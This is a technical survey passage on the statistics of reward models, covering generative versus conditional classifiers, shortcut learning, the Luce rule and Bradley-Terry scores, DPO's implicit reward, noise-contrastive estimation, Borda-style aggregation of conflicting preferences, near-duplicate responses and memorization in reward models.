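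Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, compared logistic regression, a conditional model, with naive Bayes, a joint model which assumes that the features of an input are independent of one another within each class. They proved that with unlimited data, logistic regression has an error rate at least as low as that of naive Bayes. With k features, logistic regression needs on the order of k examples to get close to its limiting error rate, while naive Bayes may need only on the order of log k, provided that enough of the features are related to the label. Naive Bayes should therefore do better on small datasets and logistic regression on large ones.

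Ng and Jordan found this pattern in most of 15 standard datasets. In a few, mainly small ones, logistic regression never caught up. They explain that Efron found no such difference in speed because his joint model estimates a full covariance matrix, which requires a number of examples at least proportional to k, and because he only considered data that satisfy the model's assumptions.

The pattern is less regular for modern networks. In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained five kinds of transformer from scratch on nine text classification datasets, with three model sizes and seven amounts of data (2,835 runs in total). With one layer, only the conditional encoder kept improving as data grew. With twelve layers, two joint models, one autoregressive and one based on diffusion, beat the encoder on small datasets, but their advantage shrank on larger ones.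 With the full data, the best large model was a masked language model, which the paper classes as "pseudo-generative". It learns to fill in hidden words and predicts the label as one more hidden word.

### Can modelling the input prevent shortcuts?

A classifier takes a shortcut when it relies on a feature that usually accompanies the label but need not. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the task is to decide whether a person is blond. Few of the blond people are men, so classifiers learn to use gender and often fail on blond men. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested whether modelling the whole input helps.

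For text, they put a label token at the start and trained a language model to predict the text that follows, which fits p(u | z). To classify a new text, they ran the model once with each label token and chose the label that made the text most probable. For images, they used diffusion models in a similar way. They trained every model from scratch and tuned it without using knowledge of the shortcut. The accuracies in the table are for either the group with the worst results or data from a new source. The conditional methods include three designed to handle shortcuts or unbalanced data.

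| Benchmark | Standard conditional classifier | Best conditional method | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (photographs), worst group | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA, worst group | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (cell images), new hospital | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images), worst region at later dates | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (online comments), worst group | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

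The improvement over the best conditional method was large on Waterbirds but negligible on CelebA. On CivilComments, the only text dataset, the improvement came with much lower accuracy on ordinary test data, at 79.8% compared with 90.6% for the standard classifier.

Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to how the gradient behaves. Once a shortcut lets a conditional classifier label most examples correctly and confidently, those examples contribute almost no gradient, so the classifier learns little else from them. They measured this on CivilComments, where the gradient for the majority group soon vanished in the conditional model but not in the generative one. The same could happen to a reward model that learns to rely on length because longer responses usually win.

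The advantage depends on the data, however. In an artificial example with one reliable feature, one shortcut that was right 90% of the time and 1,024 features of pure noise, the joint method put almost no weight on the shortcut with as few as 16 examples. Logistic regression relied on the shortcut until it was trained on thousands. When Li and colleagues made the reliable feature four times as variable, the joint method did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and shifted data. Kasa and colleagues also found their autoregressive joint model less robust to random errors in the text than the conditional encoder. With twelve layers, the joint model's performance fell by a tenth when 29% of the tokens were replaced at random, while the encoder's fell by the same amount when 32% were replaced.

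The most relevant result for reward models comes from a variation on the CivilComments experiment in which Li and colleagues moved the label token from the start of the text to the end. The network learned to predict the text without the label, which fits p(u), and to predict the label from the text, which fits p(z | u).

| What the network learned to predict | Ordinary accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
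|---|---|---|
| Label given text | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| Text, then label given text | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| Text given label | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Adding a model of the text made almost no difference to label prediction. The splitting argument implies this result when the parameters are separate, but here one network with shared weights modeled both the text and the labels. Sharing weights in a large network probably links the two tasks much less than sharing a mean does, because the network can use different parts of its capacity for each task. In the last row, the classifier compares the probability of the whole text under each label, so its predictions depend on the model of the text.

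But unlike the first network, the second predicted every token of the comment, so anyone could have added up its log-probabilities to look for unusual comments. A model can therefore learn to estimate how common its inputs are without getting better at labeling them.

### When does the distribution of inputs carry information about the labels?

Tying the parameters assumes that the inputs contain some information about how to label them. Whether they do may depend on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) presents an argument from *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf et al., 2012). The argument assumes that the distribution of a cause carries no information about the mechanism that turns the cause into its effect. If the input causes the label, p(u) is the distribution of the cause and p(z | u) is the mechanism, so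 more unlabeled inputs can't help estimate p(z | u). If the label causes the input, p(u) is the distribution of an effect. It is a mixture of the distributions p(u | z), which also determine p(z | u), so unlabeled inputs may help.

The two-normals data could arise in either way. For example, u could be a blood measurement and z could indicate a disease that raises it. The measurements of all patients would then form a mixture of two normal distributions, whose positions determine the rule for diagnosing the disease. Alternatively, u could be the dose of a drug, relative to the usual dose, and a patient could recover with probability σ(2u). The doses might happen to follow the same mixture, but a list of doses would not show how recovery depends on the dose. If doctors started to prescribe different doses, p(u) would change, but the probability of recovery at each dose would stay the same.

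In *Generalization in anti-causal learning* (2018), Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf claim that most machine learning tasks infer causes from effects. In handwriting recognition, for example, a person intends to write a 7 and then draws one. Predicting human comparisons goes from cause to effect, because an annotator reads the responses before labeling them. If the argument is right, unlabeled prompts and response pairs should reveal very little about which responses people prefer.

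The way developers build these datasets supports this view. The InstructGPT team limited the number of prompts per user, which changed the prompt distribution but not which of two given responses a labeler would prefer. Developers can also use a different language model to write the candidates, which changes p(y₁, y₂ | x) without changing labelers' preferences.

People tend to write what they value. Someone who likes short, direct answers will probably write them, and will also choose them when working as an annotator. Their taste affects both the text they write and the labels they give, so the distribution of human writing should carry some information about preferences.

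The distribution of prompts and candidate responses may provide only limited information about what people prefer. Language models write most of the candidates, so a phrase may be common because the model tends to produce it rather than because people like it, although the model did learn from human text. People also write what is quick to write. Someone answering a medical question may leave out a caveat to save time and still prefer an answer that includes it. The frequency of prompts may reflect which subjects people care about, but it has no direct bearing on which response to a given prompt is better.

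The experiments above partly test the causal argument. Readers decided which of the comments in CivilComments were toxic, so the text came before the label there too, and learning to predict the text didn't improve the label predictions. That agrees with the argument, but it is one dataset, and Li and colleagues did not add any unlabeled comments. The masked language model is evidence against the argument, because with twelve layers and the full data it beat the conditional encoder on all nine datasets. Kasa and colleagues suggest that filling in hidden words works like a round of pretraining.

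Pretraining on unlabeled text helps networks predict labels that readers gave later, which is a problem for the strict version of the argument. But pretraining could help even if common text isn't good text. A network that has learned from unlabeled text that "dreadful" and "awful" mean similar things can apply what it learns from a label on one to the other. It has then learned what words mean, which an annotator also has to know, without learning that common responses deserve higher scores.

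A more direct test would keep the labeled comparisons fixed and add different kinds of unlabeled text. If human-written answers improved the reward model's predictions and a similar number of answers written by language models did not, this would support the idea that people write what they value. If both kinds helped equally, the improvement would more likely come from knowledge of the language.

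### Why a "generative reward model" is usually still conditional

The word "generative" has two meanings here. In statistics, a generative model is a joint model, which can be used to generate new inputs. In everyday use, generative AI means any system that produces text or images. A generative reward model is generative in the everyday sense, because it is a language model that takes a prompt and one or more responses and writes a verdict, often after written reasoning.

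Let v be the text of the verdict, with tokens v₁, v₂ and so on. The usual way to train such a model on example verdicts is to minimize

−Σ log p(vₜ | x, y₁, y₂, v₁, …, vₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the verdict only. This is conditional estimation with a longer label. The prompt and the responses are always on the right of the bar, so the loss contains no term for how common they are. A developer who rewards correct verdicts with reinforcement learning doesn't add such a term either. Li and colleagues use "discriminative" in this sense when they apply it to language models that read a context and sample an answer, for example in code completion or reasoning.

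A generative reward model has a similar layout to the experiment that put the label token at the end, but the network in that experiment also learned to predict the text before the label. A generative reward model would become a joint model in the same way if its loss included the prompt and response tokens. Unlike an ordinary reward model, it still has the output layer that gives next-token probabilities. A developer can use that layer to compute a probability for the prompt and responses, but if the model was trained only on verdicts, there is no reason to expect this probability to match their frequency in the comparison data.

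A developer could also build a joint counterpart to the ordinary reward model by fitting one language model to the chosen responses and another to the rejected ones. The earlier result implies that if the two responses in each pair are independent draws given the prompt, the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for a response works as a reward score. The two log-probabilities would also indicate how typical the response is for that prompt, which their difference alone would not.

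## Is a reward score a log-probability, and of what?

Exponentiating the scores turns the Bradley-Terry formula into a ratio. Leaving out the prompt for now, the probability that response y₁ beats response y₂ is

σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) = exp r(y₁) / [exp r(y₁) + exp r(y₂)].

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a rule of the same form for human choices. Under the Luce choice rule, a person has a probability distribution p* over the options and chooses between two of them with probability

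P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = p*(y₁) / [p*(y₁) + p*(y₂)].

If annotators follow this rule, the scores r = log p* predict their choices exactly. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues therefore interpret reward modeling as estimating p*, the annotator's preference distribution (*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, 2023).

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns a distribution p* with support S, which means that S contains the responses with positive probability under p*. The pairs come from another distribution, q(y₁, y₂), which has to give positive probability to every pair of responses in S. If annotators follow the Luce rule, the expected comparison loss is lowest when

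r(y) = log p*(y) + C for every y in S,

with the same constant C throughout.

The proof starts from the earlier result that the expected loss is a constant plus a weighted average of divergences between true and predicted choice probabilities. Here q supplies the weights. They are all positive, so at the minimum every divergence is zero and

σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) = σ(log p*(y₁) − log p*(y₂)) for all pairs.

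The sigmoid is strictly increasing, so the two differences are equal. Rearranging gives r(y₁) − log p*(y₁) = r(y₂) − log p*(y₂), so r(y) − log p*(y) has the same value, C, for every response y.

The solution doesn't depend on q. For a finite set of responses, a connected comparison graph would be enough, but real datasets don't have even that, because annotators see only a few of the possible responses to each prompt.

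Dumoulin and colleagues tested the result using numbers between −10 and 10 as responses. Their simulated annotator's preference distribution had two peaks, with 40% in a narrow normal distribution around −2.5 and 60% in a wider one around 2.5. They drew 32,768 pairs uniformly, had the annotator choose by the Luce rule, and trained a small network on the choices. The network's exponentiated scores, rescaled to integrate to one, closely matched the two peaks.

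The inputs in this experiment were uniformly distributed, so a value of 2.5 was as common in the training pairs as a value of 5.5. The correct scores for the two values, however, differ by 4.5. A network that scored inputs by how common they were would have given both values the same score.

### Preferred responses and common responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, P, Q and S. The annotator's preference distribution gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A language model generates them with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and each pair the annotator compares consists of two independent draws from that model.

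| Response | Preference distribution | Its logarithm | Candidate distribution | Its logarithm | Share of all winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6 | −0.51 | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.16 |
| Q | 0.3 | −1.20 | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.14 |
| S | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.8 | −0.22 | 0.70 |

The annotator prefers P to Q with probability 0.6/0.9, or 0.67, and Q to S with probability 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. The best-fitting scores put P above Q by log 2, or 0.69, and Q above S by log 3, or 1.10. These are the gaps in the third column. If the scores followed the candidate distribution, P and Q would score the same and S would score 2.08 higher.

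S is the least preferred response, yet it makes up 70% of the winners, mostly because it so often competes with itself. A language model trained to imitate the winners would therefore write S most of the time. The comparison loss avoids this because it uses each winner only in relation to the response it beat.

The numbers in the preference distribution can be read as the share of time an annotator would hold each response in a simple procedure. The annotator holds one response at a time, is repeatedly offered another drawn uniformly from the three, and chooses which to keep by the Luce rule. In the long run, the annotator holds P 60% of the time, Q 30% and S 10%. These numbers need not be the frequencies of anything that people write or read. Dumoulin and colleagues note that psychologists have used this kind of procedure to sample from people's preference distributions.

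With prompts included, the theorem applies to each prompt separately:

r(x, y) = log p*(y | x) + c(x).

The preference distribution has to sum to one over the responses to each prompt, so exp r(x, y) needs a separate normalizing constant for each prompt. The comparisons don't determine these constants, which are the prompt offsets in another form. Even a normalized score wouldn't measure how common the prompt is, because p*(y | x) is a distribution over responses to a given prompt.

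### When annotators don't follow the Luce rule

When responses differ in length, the preference distribution can't be equated with the distribution of text that an annotator would write. Suppose someone answers a question with "Yes" half the time, and otherwise gives an explanation in one of a thousand equally likely wordings. Each wording then has a probability of 0.0005. If they chose between responses by the Luce rule with these probabilities, they would choose "Yes" over any given explanation 99.9% of the time, even though they give explanations as often as they answer "Yes".

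Dumoulin and colleagues show the same effect with language models as simulated annotators. They trained one only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens and applied the Luce rule to its probabilities. This annotator preferred sentences of at most 20 tokens to sentences of at least 30 tokens about 97% of the time. When they instead raised each sentence's probability to the power of one over its length, the figure fell to 5%. Real annotators tend to slightly prefer longer responses, so the second rule is more realistic, but that doesn't show that people follow it.

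The rule also fails when a pool of annotators has opposite tastes. Trained on one simulated annotator who liked iced coffee and one who liked hot coffee, the model learned to favor lukewarm coffee.

Dumoulin and colleagues extend their theorem to a family of choice rules whose scores have the form f(y) · log p(y) + g(y), where f is positive. The Luce rule sets f to 1 and g to 0, and the length-adjusted rule sets f to one over the length. A developer who knows f and g can recover p from unlimited comparisons. But the same labels can be consistent with several rules, each implying a different p. The reward model would make the same predictions in each case, so the developer can't use its accuracy to determine which distribution its scores represent.

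### The implicit reward in DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It rests on the earlier formula for the optimal policy. Solved for the reward, that formula gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from the comparison loss. The first term is the implicit reward. DPO uses it in place of the score in that loss and trains π, so the language model itself serves as the reward model.

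The implicit reward is β times the logarithm of a ratio of two real probabilities. It measures how much more readily the trained model writes a response than the starting model did. If annotators follow the Luce rule, as Dumoulin and colleagues prove, the best-fitting π is proportional to π₀(y | x) · p*(y | x)^(1/β). In the example, with β = 1 and the candidate distribution as the starting model, this gives:

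| Response | Starting model | Trained model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1 | 0.35 | 1.26 |
| Q | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| S | 0.8 | 0.47 | −0.53 |

The gaps between the implicit rewards are again 0.69 and 1.10, so they follow the preference distribution. The trained model's probabilities still depend on how often the starting model wrote each response, which is why S remains the most common. When Dumoulin and colleagues ran DPO on their one-dimensional problem with β set to 1, 4 and 16, the results agreed with this formula.

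In this example, the distribution inferred from the labels also depends heavily on the assumed choice rule. Suppose that instead of following the Luce rule, annotators judge a response by how much more probable it is under their own distribution p than under the starting model. Dumoulin and colleagues show that DPO then recovers p exactly. On that assumption, the same labels would imply an annotator distribution of 0.35, 0.18 and 0.47, with S as the most probable response.

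DPO does determine the prompt offset, because π and π₀ each sum to one over responses, but the offset contains no information about how common the prompt is.

### Recovering a density from comparisons

A reward model provides p* only up to a constant and has no way of drawing samples from it. Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025), in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, describe a method that does produce samples. It starts with how often each item wins. If both candidates are independent draws from a density λ, the density of winners is

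p_w(y) = 2λ(y) ∫ σ([log p(y) − log p(y′)] / s) λ(y′) dy′,

where p is the density to recover and s measures how noisy the choices are. With s = 1, this is the Luce rule again. If the three responses P, Q and S were equally common as candidates, they would make up 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 of the winners. This is a flattened version of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, because even a weak response wins some of its comparisons. With the original candidate distribution, the shares were 0.16, 0.14 and 0.70, so the winners show what the annotator prefers only after a correction for λ.

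Mikkola and colleagues prove that if λ is uniform,

∇ log p(y) = τ(y) ∇ log p_w(y),

where ∇ log p is the gradient of the log-density and τ(y) is a positive number that varies from place to place. (Statisticians call this gradient the "score", which has nothing to do with a reward model's score.) The two gradients point in the same direction, so τ only has to correct the length. The method has three steps:

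1. Train a diffusion model on the winners and losers to estimate ∇ log p_w.
2. Fit a Bradley-Terry network to the same comparisons. It gives ratios p(y′)/p(y), from which a formula gives τ.
3. Start from random points and repeatedly move them along the rescaled gradient, with some added noise, until they approximate samples from p.

Besides the labeled pairs, the method requires the researcher to know λ, the distribution of candidates, because a nonuniform λ requires a change of coordinates that makes it uniform. λ also has to cover the whole support of p, and p has to be smooth. The comparisons do not reveal λ, and Mikkola and colleagues say that estimating it would be an additional step for public preference data.

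Exact recovery also requires assuming the correct type and amount of noise. If an annotator prefers P to Q two times out of three, P is twice as probable as Q if the noise level s is 1, but four times as probable if s is 2. In simulations, the method tolerated moderate mistakes about the noise. On one two-dimensional target, its error was 0.37 when the assumed noise level was right and 0.60 when the true level was about six times higher than assumed.

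Most of the tests used 1,000 comparisons per dimension. On the same target, the method cut the error of an earlier approach from 1.37 to 0.37, but on a 16-dimensional normal distribution it reduced the error only from 5.50 to 5.00. For text, a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 10²²⁴ sequences of 50 tokens, so no dataset of comparisons could cover more than a tiny fraction of them. Dumoulin and colleagues suggest that comparisons may still steer language models because pretrained models generate plausible text, or because steering doesn't require the full preference distribution.

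In another experiment, Mikkola and colleagues asked a language model, Claude 3 Haiku, for 220 judgments about what houses in California are like. The distribution they recovered from these judgments resembled the real housing data in several respects. The mean house age was 27.6 years, compared with 28.6 in the data, but the mean of the population variable was 2,998 instead of 1,425. Nobody knows the model's beliefs, so the error in the population mean could come from the method or from the beliefs.

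The labels in the housing experiment recorded which option the language model rated more likely, so the method estimated a belief about how common different houses are. If the labels had recorded which house people would rather live in, the method would have estimated a preference distribution from the same pairs.

### When the winner is the real example

Noise-contrastive estimation uses comparisons to learn the distribution of data. Michael Gutmann and Aapo Hyvärinen developed it for models whose probabilities take a lot of computation to normalize. A language model, for example, has to sum over its whole vocabulary to turn scores into next-word probabilities. Noise-contrastive estimation avoids this sum by training the model to tell real words from words drawn from a known noise distribution.

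Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, analyze a version based on ranking. Let x be the preceding words, y₀ the word that really followed, and y₁ a word from the noise distribution p_N. With one noise word per example, the loss is

−log σ(s̄(x, y₀) − s̄(x, y₁)).

This is the reward model's loss, with the real word as the chosen response and the noise word as the rejected one. Ma and Collins prove that with unlimited data, the best-fitting scores are

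s̄(x, y) = log[p(y | x) / p_N(y)] + c(x).

Adding log p_N(y), which the developer knows, to the score gives the word's log-probability up to an offset. This is a special case of the earlier result for independent draws, where the score was the log-ratio between the distributions of chosen and rejected responses.

The three responses show the difference. Suppose P, Q and S appear in real text with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and in the noise with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8:

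| What the label records | Score of P minus score of Q | Score of Q minus score of S |
|---|---|---|
| Which response a person prefers | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| Which response is real | 0.69 | 3.18 |

S now scores much lower because it is common in the noise and rare in real text. Adding each response's log-probability under the noise to its score brings the second gap back to 1.10. Both rows use the same architecture and loss, but only the second row's labels depend on how common each response is.

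Even this method doesn't teach the model how common each context is. The real word and the noise word follow the same context x, so p(x) cancels and c(x) remains undetermined. To teach the model p(x) by comparing real examples with fake ones, a developer would have to include fake contexts as well as fake words.

Ma and Collins also analyze a version that judges each word separately as real or noise. This loss determines the offset because it depends on each score itself, not on the difference between scores. The offset then has to normalize p(y | x), and a model that can't represent the right normalizer for every context gets the probabilities wrong. In one small example, the true probability of a word is 0.25, but the method gives 0.30 even with unlimited data.

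In Ma and Collins's experiments on newspaper text, the networks seemed flexible enough to learn the normalizers approximately. The largest reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 75.9 with separate judgments and 77.5 with ranking. Adding a term that pushes the logarithm of each normalizer towards zero improved the ranking version to 75.0. Fixing the offset therefore doesn't have to make predictions worse. But these offsets only normalize the next-word probabilities, so they don't measure how common the context is.

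### Training the offset to hold the input density

An image classifier has a free offset too. It computes one number, a logit, for each class, and turns the logits into class probabilities:

p(z | u) = exp f_z(u) / Σ exp f_z′(u),

where u is the image and f_z(u) is the logit for class z. Logits of 2 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 102 and 100. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, use this freedom to store a density. They define

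log p(u) = log Σ exp f_z(u) − log Z,

where the sum runs over the classes and Z is a single constant for all images. The second image would then have a log-density 100 higher than the first.

This definition applies to any classifier, but ordinary training does not fit the density to the data. Grathwohl and colleagues therefore maximize log p(u) + log p(z | u). The second term is the usual classification objective. Maximizing the first raises log Σ exp f_z(u) for real images and lowers it for images that are probable under the model. The training procedure finds such images by repeatedly changing the pixels of an artificial image in the direction that increases its density, adding noise at each step.

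The resulting joint energy-based model classified 92.9% of images correctly on CIFAR10, a dataset of small photographs of ten kinds of object, compared with 93.6% for the same architecture with ordinary training. On a similar dataset with 100 kinds, accuracy fell from 74.2% to 72.2%, but calibration became nearly perfect.

The density was less useful for recognizing unfamiliar images. The table gives the probability that a random CIFAR10 image scores higher on a measure than a random image from another source, so 0.50 is chance. Confidence is the probability of the most likely class.

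| Other source | Density, joint model | Confidence, joint model | Confidence, ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Blends of CIFAR10 images | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Other kinds of object | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.62 |

The joint model's confidence separated the images better than its density did in all four cases. An image can have a high density and still be atypical if the density falls off steeply around it. Grathwohl and colleagues found that this steepness was a much better indicator of atypicality than the density.

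For a reward model, the closest equivalent would treat the prompt as the image and the possible responses as the classes. Training would set the prompt offset so that

log Σ exp r(x, y) = log p(x) + constant,

where the sum runs over all responses to x. The developer would combine the comparison loss with a second loss that raises this sum for real prompts and lowers it for prompts sampled from the model. Differences between scores would still predict preferences. In practice, nobody can sum over all possible responses, so a separate language model for the prompts would be easier to train and would give log p(x) directly.

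A reward model has no similar place to store the frequency of a response. A classifier has one free offset for every input, but a reward model has only one for each prompt, because the comparisons fix the differences between the scores of that prompt's responses. In the example, the scores have to rank S last because the annotator likes it least, so the model would need a second output to rank S first as the most common candidate.

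A second output would also be safer for the prompt's log-probability, log p(x). If the score included it, a filter with a fixed threshold would favor responses to common prompts, even when those responses were bad.

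## What traces of the training text remain in the scores?

The training text can affect a reward model's scores even though the comparison loss has no term for how common a prompt or response is. If no set of scores fits all the annotators' choices, the best fit depends on which pairs they saw. A reward model also starts as a language model, so its scores may reflect some of what it learned in pretraining.

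### When no scores fit every preference

Suppose a prompt has three responses, A, B and C. From best to worst, 60% of annotators rank them A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Everyone chooses according to their own ranking, and the developers pool the labels without recording who gave them. A then beats each of the others 60% of the time, and B always beats C.

No scores reproduce these percentages. A does equally well against B and C, which would require B and C to have the same score, yet B always beats C. If annotators see the three pairs equally often, the best fit puts B 0.31 above A, and A 1.24 above C:

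| Choice | Share of annotators | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model ranks B above A although most annotators prefer A. If the developers remove C, A and B are the only remaining pair, so the model can fit the data exactly, and it scores A above B by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The ranking reverses even though the annotators' preferences between A and B haven't changed.

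The reason is that at the best fit, the gradient with respect to every score is zero. If both candidates in a pair are independent draws from a distribution w, this means that for each response y,

Σ w(y′) P(y preferred to y′) = Σ w(y′) σ(r(y) − r(y′)),

where both sums run over the possible opponents y′. The left side is the rate at which y beats a random candidate, counting an encounter with itself as half a win. The right side is the win rate that the model predicts. It is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher win rate must also have a higher score.

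If all responses are equally common, ranking them by win rate gives the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that scores fitted to uniformly sampled pairs, with a penalty on large scores, always rank responses in this order. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves a version for responses with unequal weights.

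In the example, A's win rate minus B's is 0.1 − 0.5w(C), so A scores higher only if C makes up less than a fifth of the candidates. The table assumes that A and B are equally common:

| Share of C among candidates | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Score of A minus score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | 45% | 0.41 |
| 10% | 55.5% | 50.5% | 0.21 |
| 20% | 56% | 56% | 0 |
| 33% | 56.7% | 63.3% | −0.31 |
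| 60% | 58% | 78% | −1.10 |

The order of A and B therefore depends on how often the language model writes C, a response that nobody ranks first. The candidate distribution affects the scores, but as with the cyclic preferences earlier, it can't be inferred from them, because A would also score 0.31 below B if the model never wrote C and 58% of annotators preferred B.

A beats each of the other responses head to head, so it is what voting theorists call the Condorcet winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to choose such a winner among the known weaknesses that reward modeling inherits from the Borda count. It also notes that RLHF, unlike an election, has no fixed list of candidates. The possible responses form a vast space, and the model changes while developers collect the data.

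Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda count equals its average percentile, which is the share of candidates an annotator likes less, averaged over annotators. The scores therefore reflect a response's rank among the candidates but not how strongly anyone feels about it. In their synthetic test, the responses are numbers from 0 to 1. All annotators value a response below 0.8 at the number itself. For a response a of 0.8 or more, half the annotators assign a value of 2a and the rest assign 0. Response 0.9 is worth 0.9 on average, but its Borda count is 0.5, the same as response 0.4's. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

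### Near-duplicates

Language models often write several versions of the same answer. Suppose annotators compare three answers, A, B and C, and treat all wordings of the same answer alike. With one wording of each, B scores highest. With four wordings of A, one of B and one of C, C's share of the responses falls from a third to a sixth, and all four wordings of A score higher than B.

Procaccia and colleagues call such near-copies approximate clones. They require that the change in scores from adding a response shrink to zero as that response gets closer to an existing one, but only when the labels in the dataset match the annotators' true preference rates. Standard training with a penalty on large scores does not meet this requirement. Their alternative multiplies the loss for each pair by the weights of its two responses. A response's weight is the share of the response space that lies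 closer to it than to any other response in the dataset.

They illustrate the weights on a square with responses at three corners: (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near-copy of the last response is added at (0.9, 1), it gets a weight of 0.395, and the original's weight drops to 0.025. Their combined weight is 0.42, close to the original 0.375, and the other two weights barely change.

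Responses with fewer close neighbors get higher weights, so the weights roughly estimate how rare each response is. The developer has to calculate the weights separately, using a measure of distance between texts.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on the prompt "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. The standard method gave romance the highest average score on the original dataset, but gave art the highest after near-duplicates were added. The weighted method gave roughly the same averages for both datasets. The researchers say that ordinary descriptions of Paris may not divide so neatly into topics. The experiment shows that duplicates can change which topic scores highest, but with one prompt and simulated annotators, it doesn't show how often this happens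 in real datasets.

### When does the choice of pairs stop mattering?

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* proves that the weights on pairs have no effect on the scores if the pooled preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model and the network can represent them. The first condition holds for a single annotator who chooses by that model, but usually not for a group of such annotators, because the average of their choice probabilities need not correspond to any set of scores.

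A weaker condition fixes the order of the scores but not the gaps between them. Suppose each response has a value that all annotators share, and an annotator's own opinion differs from it only by random noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores rank responses by their shared value if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every response, and if small differences in value affect people's choices. The probability that one response beats another then depends only on the difference between their values, so the more valuable of two responses has the higher win rate whatever other candidates they are compared with.

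The compromise would also disappear if each response appeared in only one comparison and the network could score every response independently. Real datasets often meet the first condition, but the network's shared parameters lead it to give similar scores to similar responses. Thousands of short, blunt answers to different questions can then have the same effect as C.

Developers can also remove the conflict by telling the network what the disagreement depends on, such as who labeled the pair or which instructions they followed. Siththaranjan and colleagues show what happens without this information, using Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. For half the comparisons, annotators chose the more helpful response, and for the other half the more harmless one. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then measured how often each model preferred a harmful response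 to a safe one on prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training:

| Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The third model's results lie between those of the other two. Its scores reflect the mixture of labels, but its inputs do not indicate which instructions applied. The researchers tried only one mixture, so the experiment does not show how the results would change with a different one.

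They also propose a way to detect such conflicts. Their modified reward model gives each response a mean score and a variance, and the variance can represent disagreement that the text doesn't explain. They then calculate what share of the total variation comes from differences between the means. In one version of the method, this share was 89% for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and 53% for the two combined.

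### Memorized patterns in the dataset

A network can also memorize individual comparisons. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) measured this in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* by training 25 copies of a reward model, each on a different random subset of a dataset. Each comparison was in 20 subsets and missing from the other five. A comparison would have a memorization score of 0.3 if the models trained on it gave the correct label an average probability of 0.9 and the other models gave it 0.6.

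The researchers used two datasets in which people chatted with language models and chose among the responses. PRISM has about 58,000 comparisons from 1,400 people, with responses from 21 language models. Community has 137,000 comparisons from 770 people, with all responses from a single language model. To find out which comparisons the reward models memorized, the researchers described each response by 84 features, such as length, tone and whether it complied with the request. They added information about the users and models, then trained a small network to predict the memorization scores from the differences between the two responses. The network explained 39% of the variance in the scores for PRISM and 33% for Community.

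The size of a person's preference was one of the strongest predictors. When someone strongly preferred a response, the reward models became very confident about that comparison if they had trained on it, but hardly more confident than usual if they hadn't. In PRISM, this is partly by design, because the training loss used people's ratings. The pattern also appeared in Community, where the reward model was not given the size of the preference, which the researchers inferred from other users' annotations.

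Other important predictors concerned how the developers had built the datasets:

- In PRISM, it mattered which language model had written each response. The reward models learned to favor the style of some language models, which people also tended to prefer. When a person chose the response of a less popular model, the reward models did moderately worse if they had trained on that comparison and much worse if they hadn't.
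- In Community, the reward models did much worse on new comparisons from people with at most a secondary education. These people didn't differ from other users in their English or their choice of topics. But almost all of them came from a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education.

These are correlations, and each estimate for unseen comparisons comes from only five training runs. The researchers repeated a smaller version of the experiment with a larger model from the same family and reached the same conclusions.

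A memorized comparison leaves a direct trace of the training set in the scores, because the gap between its two scores is larger than it would otherwise have been. But a single reward model isn't enough to tell which gaps are larger for this reason. A gap of 3 could belong to an ordinary comparison from the training set or to a new comparison with an obvious answer. The experiment therefore needed models trained with and without each comparison.

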